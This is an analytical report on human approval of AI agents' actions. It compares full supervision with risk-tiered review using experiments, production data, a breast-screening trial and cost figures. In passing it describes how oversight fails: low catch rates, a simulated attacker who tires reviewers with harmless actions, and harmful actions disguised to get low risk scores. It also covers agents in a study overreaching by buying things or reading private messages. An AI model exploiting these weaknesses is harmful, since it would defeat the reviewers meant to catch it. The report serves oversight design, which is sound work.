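These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on their type. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

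Staying alert to automation bias is the hardest of these to achieve. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, training or a line in the reviewer's instructions won't be enough. A company would have to change the reviewer's task, for example by having her choose before she sees the agent's recommendation, or by showing her evidence the agent didn't select. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rules of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically follow them at every decision.

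Separating observation from action makes it easier to give a reviewer the power to intervene, because she can refuse a proposal before anything has changed. But a reviewer with that power may still miss most harmful actions. Anthropic's testers caught one in seven. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a reviewer's measured catch rate is much better evidence of effective oversight than her power to refuse.

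## Throughput and safety compared with full supervision

A team that has measured what share of harmful actions its reviewer catches can work out whether the reviewer should check every action or only the riskier ones. Reviewing fewer actions takes less time. It also prevents more harm if the reviewer's judgement improves enough to make up for the harmful actions she never sees.

### When reviewing less stops more harm

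The comparison depends on three rates:

- s is the share of harmful actions that the sorter flags. The sorter is the rule or classifier that decides which actions go to the reviewer.
- r(full) is the reviewer's catch rate when she reviews everything.
- r(tiered) is her catch rate when she reviews only flagged actions.

Under full supervision, she stops a share r(full) of the harmful actions. Under risk-tiered review, she can stop a harmful action only if the sorter flags it first, so the share is s × r(tiered). Risk-tiered review therefore stops more harm only when:

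s × r(tiered) > r(full)

Because s can't exceed 1, sorting alone never helps. Any gain has to come from better review of fewer actions.

Anthropic's testers refused 143 dangerous commands, and its classifier flagged 137 of those. If the testers had seen only the flagged commands and had been just as inattentive, they would have stopped six fewer dangerous commands than under full review.

The reviewers' catch rate on the 937 flagged commands would have had to rise from 14.6% to 15.3% to match full supervision. The required increase is small because they caught so little to begin with. A reviewer who catches 80% under full supervision would need to catch 90% of what the same classifier sends her. A reviewer who already catches more than 89%, the classifier's own catch rate, can't gain from using it.

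The formula counts all harmful actions equally, which can mislead. Suppose nine harmful actions would cost $100 each and a tenth would cost $20,000. A sorter that flags the nine and misses the tenth has a catch rate of 90% but lets through 96% of the damage. A team should therefore also calculate the rates weighted by dollar value.

The formula also assumes that every action reaches the check, which separation makes more likely under either kind of review.

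### A day of 1,000 actions

Suppose the shop's agents attempt 1,000 actions in a day, 10 of them harmful. Under full supervision with a plain prompt, the engineer spends 16.3 seconds on each action, or 4.5 hours in total. If she catches 13.6% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, 8.6 get through.

Under risk-tiered review, suppose the sorter flags 89% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

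1. It flags 8.9 harmful actions and 49.5 harmless ones, about 58 in all.
2. The engineer spends 33.2 seconds on each, because she now sees richer evidence. That takes her 32 minutes.
3. She refuses 75.8% of the 8.9 harmful actions, or 6.7.
4. The other 3.3 get through: the sorter missed 1.1 of them, and she approved 2.2.

| Design | Actions reviewed | Reviewer's time | Harmful actions that get through |
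|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision, plain prompt | 1,000 | 4.5 hours | 8.6 |
| Risk-tiered review, richer evidence | 58 | 32 minutes | 3.3 |
| Full supervision, richer evidence | 1,000 | 9.2 hours | 2.4, if her catch rate holds |

These inputs come from different experiments. The 13.6% and 89% figures come from Anthropic. Both review times and the 75.8% come from the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, in which half the requests were malicious. The 5% is an assumption. The calculation therefore assumes a distracted reviewer under full supervision and an alert one under risk-tiered review, which exaggerates the difference between the two designs.

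A fairer comparison takes both of the reviewer's catch rates from Hossain and colleagues. Their volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests with the plain prompt, so full supervision would let 5.5 harmful actions through. Risk-tiered review would still let fewer through, but the difference is smaller.

Full supervision becomes safer if the reviewer catches more than 67.5% of the harmful actions, the share that risk-tiered review stops in this example. If a reviewer could keep up a 75.8% catch rate all day, only 2.4 harmful actions would get through. But full supervision would take 9.2 hours, which is more than one shift, and the volunteers in the study made only 12 decisions each.

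Full supervision with richer evidence takes 8.7 more hours than risk-tiered review and stops 0.8 more harmful actions, which is about ten hours for each one. At $60 an hour, each costs roughly $625 to stop. That is expensive for an average harmful action, but far less than the loss from deleting a $200,000 table. The team can get the same protection against deletions for much less by sending every deletion to the engineer and still sorting the rest by risk.

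Full supervision also blocks more useful work. Volunteers refused 8.3% of legitimate requests with the plain prompt and 14.2% with the richest evidence. At those rates, the engineer would refuse 82 harmless actions a day under full supervision and 7 under risk-tiered review. The real numbers would probably be lower, since Claude Code users reject only 3% of all prompts.

In an eight-hour shift, one engineer could cover about 1,770 actions under full supervision or 14,900 under risk-tiered review. But a company that uses the saved time to run more agents gives up some of the safety. Beyond about 2,650 actions a day, risk-tiered review lets through more harm in total than full supervision of the original 1,000 did.

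The team could also block every flagged action without human review. Only 1.1 harmful actions would then get through, but the sorter would block about 50 harmless ones. When the engineer reviews the flagged actions, they approve about 42 of those harmless actions but also 2.2 harmful ones. Review therefore recovers useful work but makes the system less safe. Hossain and colleagues tested automatic refusal with their monitor, which also blocked actions when its records were incomplete. The share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

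### Skipping the reads

A team can save most of the reviewer's time by reviewing only changes, without a sorter that judges risk. In the slow-checkout incident, 20 of the agent's 22 tool calls were reads. At that ratio, a day of 1,000 actions contains about 91 changes, which the engineer could review with the richer evidence in 50 minutes. If all ten harmful actions are changes, she would let 2.4 through, compared with 3.3 under risk-tiered review, which takes 18 minutes less.

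The ratio is from an invented incident, but OpenAI's figures for Codex are similar, with 7.2% of actions going beyond the sandbox. A read-only credential makes it much safer to leave reads unreviewed, although the team still needs protection against leaks and heavy queries.

This option works best for agents that mostly investigate. An agent that tunes a database might make hundreds of changes a day, and the engineer would again have too many to review carefully. The team would then also need to sort the changes by risk.

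### A reviewer who tires

Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called the reviewer's capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, this happens at the 65th review. If the system escalates all 125 actions in Turan's test set, the reviewer's catch rate is only 20% for almost half of them.

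| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger that passes at that rate | Danger that passes if everything goes to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, risk-tiered review stops 58% of the dangerous actions, compared with 43% for full supervision. The sorter misses some dangerous actions, but the reviewer is less tired when checking the actions that still need review.

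As Turan says, this result follows from the fatigue he assumed. If the simulated reviewer never tired, she would catch everything under full supervision, and any sorting could only make things worse. Nobody has fitted the two-point decline to data from real people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also too optimistic, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

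An attacker can exploit the same assumption. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. One policy escalates 88% of routine actions, so after 50 harmless actions the reviewer has handled 44, and she approves the malicious one 40% of the time. Under a policy that escalates 26%, she stays fully reliable until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time under either policy, so a team also needs to limit how many requests an agent can make.

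### Rules that users write themselves

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared full supervision with two ways of reducing prompts. In August 2026, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email and travel. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, the day's tasks required 11. The other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

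One group approved every action. A second saw only the actions a language model escalated. A third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model escalates | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
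| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The second group comes close to a direct test of the formula. The model escalated all seven overreaching actions, so s was 1, and risk-tiered review would have blocked more overreach if people in this group had judged the remaining prompts any better than the first group did. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the first group, but blocked slightly less overreach, a difference small enough to be chance.

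This is evidence that fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful. It is weak evidence about a long working day, because 18 prompts are unlikely to exhaust anyone. Overreach was also common in the first group, at 7 of 18 actions, so its rarity was not much of a problem for sorting to fix.

After statistical adjustment, the group that wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the gap was 25.0 points in the original randomised sample.

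Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions later. Prompts fell by 7.1 per person, but five actions belonged to none of the four categories and ran automatically for everyone in this group, so participants' own rules removed only about two prompts each.

Most of the damage came from people approving overreaching actions when prompted. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. If they had approved only 40.3%, their group would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than full supervision did. Yan's study can't show why they approved more. Writing rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

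The overreaching actions were also fairly mild, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. But the result should concern any team that writes rules for an executor, because the protection from an "ask" rule depends on the judgment of the person who answers. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no required ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

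### Why catch rates differ so much

People stopped anywhere from 13.6% to 75.8% of unwanted actions in these experiments.

| Reviewers | Share of actions that were unwanted | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One command per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, plain prompt | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, richest evidence | 50% | 75.8% |
| Yan's participants, every action | 39% | 59.6% |
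| Yan's participants, escalated actions only | 70% | 53.9% |

Rarity and distraction probably explain part of the gap, but the kind of action also matters a lot. Among Yan's participants who were asked to approve each action, 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused to let it call the airport. This difference in catch rates, among the same people using the same screen, is slightly larger than the difference between the studies.

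People also have to be able to tell what an action will do. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, while a shell command can hide its effects in a script. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested how much this matters, using a language model as the approver. Given only the command, the model let harm through in 44.1% of cases. Adding the full conversation reduced that to 17.6% but raised the share of similar harmless commands it blocked from 52.0% to 61.8%. When it was given evidence of the command's effects before they became final, it let harm through in 1.0% of cases and blocked no harmless commands, even without the conversation.

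People may not respond as a model does, but Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also improved a lot when they had better evidence. A team that can make only one improvement should probably show its reviewer what the action will change rather than reduce the number of prompts.

The timing of the evidence matters too. *Shall We Approve?* also tested YoloFS, the staged file system, which shows the agent its file changes after a command has run and lets it undo them. Harm remained in 21.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% with no approval at all, because nobody can recall a credential once a command has sent it. Staging protects files, but it doesn't replace checking an action that sends information out before it runs.

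### Anthropic's production sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

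This supports the experiment with testers and has the advantage of involving people's own code. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, and each had 24 sessions with serious harm. If the systems flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though neither mode was safer.

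Users also chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have had different habits or less risky projects. Manual approval in Claude Code isn't quite full supervision, because about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by assigning the mode at random and counting harm across all sessions.

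The evidence on output has similar problems. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval). Fewer interruptions could well explain the increase, but the busiest programmers have the most to gain from auto mode and may have been more likely to switch it on. Someone also has to review each pull request, so the extra ones may create work for colleagues that offsets some of the time saved on prompts.

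### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best test of risk-tiered review comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening X-ray for breast cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either that routine or screening with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Two radiologists read the 7.2% of examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest.

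*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
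| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost no increase in false positives. This shows that reviewers can do less work and catch more in a real programme, where 16 radiologists were doing their ordinary jobs and cancer was rare.

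The extra detections must have come from better reading rather than from sorting because, as the formula shows, removing the second radiologist from low-risk examinations can only reduce the number of cancers found. Radiologists in the trial had two kinds of help with reading. The AI marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more, and radiologists looked at these marks after reading the image themselves. They could also see the risk score, which Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed them so that they would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

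*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study of several ways of using AI, separates these effects more clearly. In a triage model, where AI replaced the second reader for some examinations, workload fell by 44% and screening missed one cancer that routine double reading had found. When AI added a reading to the usual process, screening found more cancers but workload rose by 6%.

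The gain in MASAI is also large compared with other trials. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 4% gain when AI replaced one of two radiologists, and a 13.8% gain in a Korean trial where AI helped a single reader. The review advises against averaging the three trials because they addressed different questions.

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result met that goal, but the confidence interval is too wide to show that AI reduced the rate.

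The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have stayed unnoticed for at least two years. Finding them early may still help the women, but the number of extra detections overstates how many near-term misses the AI prevented.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every woman's examination. The trial supports giving high-risk cases more attention and low-risk cases less, but it didn't test letting low-risk cases skip human review, as an agent's approval queue might. It also involved no adversary, whereas an attacker can disguise an agent's harmful action as a routine one to get a low risk score.

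Cutting readings sharply doesn't always save much time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, found that halving readings would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because each reading takes only 30 to 60 seconds. At that speed, the 48,444 readings saved in MASAI amount to between 400 and 800 hours over 20 months, shared among 16 radiologists. An engineer who spends little of her day on approvals may also save little time, although she also benefits from fewer interruptions.

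### What oversight costs

Human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI customer-service agent in a bank, according to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB. Pan attributes the figure to the consulting firm McKinsey and uses it to argue that banks should reserve human approval for riskier actions, such as a large transfer to a new recipient.

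The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, published in 2026. McKinsey puts the cost of running the model at 20 to 25% of variable costs and oversight at 70 to 75%. It doesn't say how many banks or agents it studied, or how it measured the time staff spent on oversight. The percentages also leave out fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey says tasks such as writing code use much more computing, so oversight would probably be a smaller share of their variable costs.

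People plausibly cost more than computing for this kind of work, but the figure is too loosely sourced to use in a budget. It also doesn't show what full supervision costs, because McKinsey doesn't say how much of the agent's work people reviewed. For a different task, signing up new bank customers, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs.

The missing share greatly affects the estimated savings. Suppose an agent has variable costs of $100, of which $72 pays people to review 15% of its runs. If the cost per review stayed the same, reviewing every run would cost $480 and raise the total to $508. If the $72 instead covered every run, cutting reviews to 15% would reduce the total to about $39. To estimate what risk-tiered review would save, a bank therefore has to record how many runs its staff review and how long each review takes.
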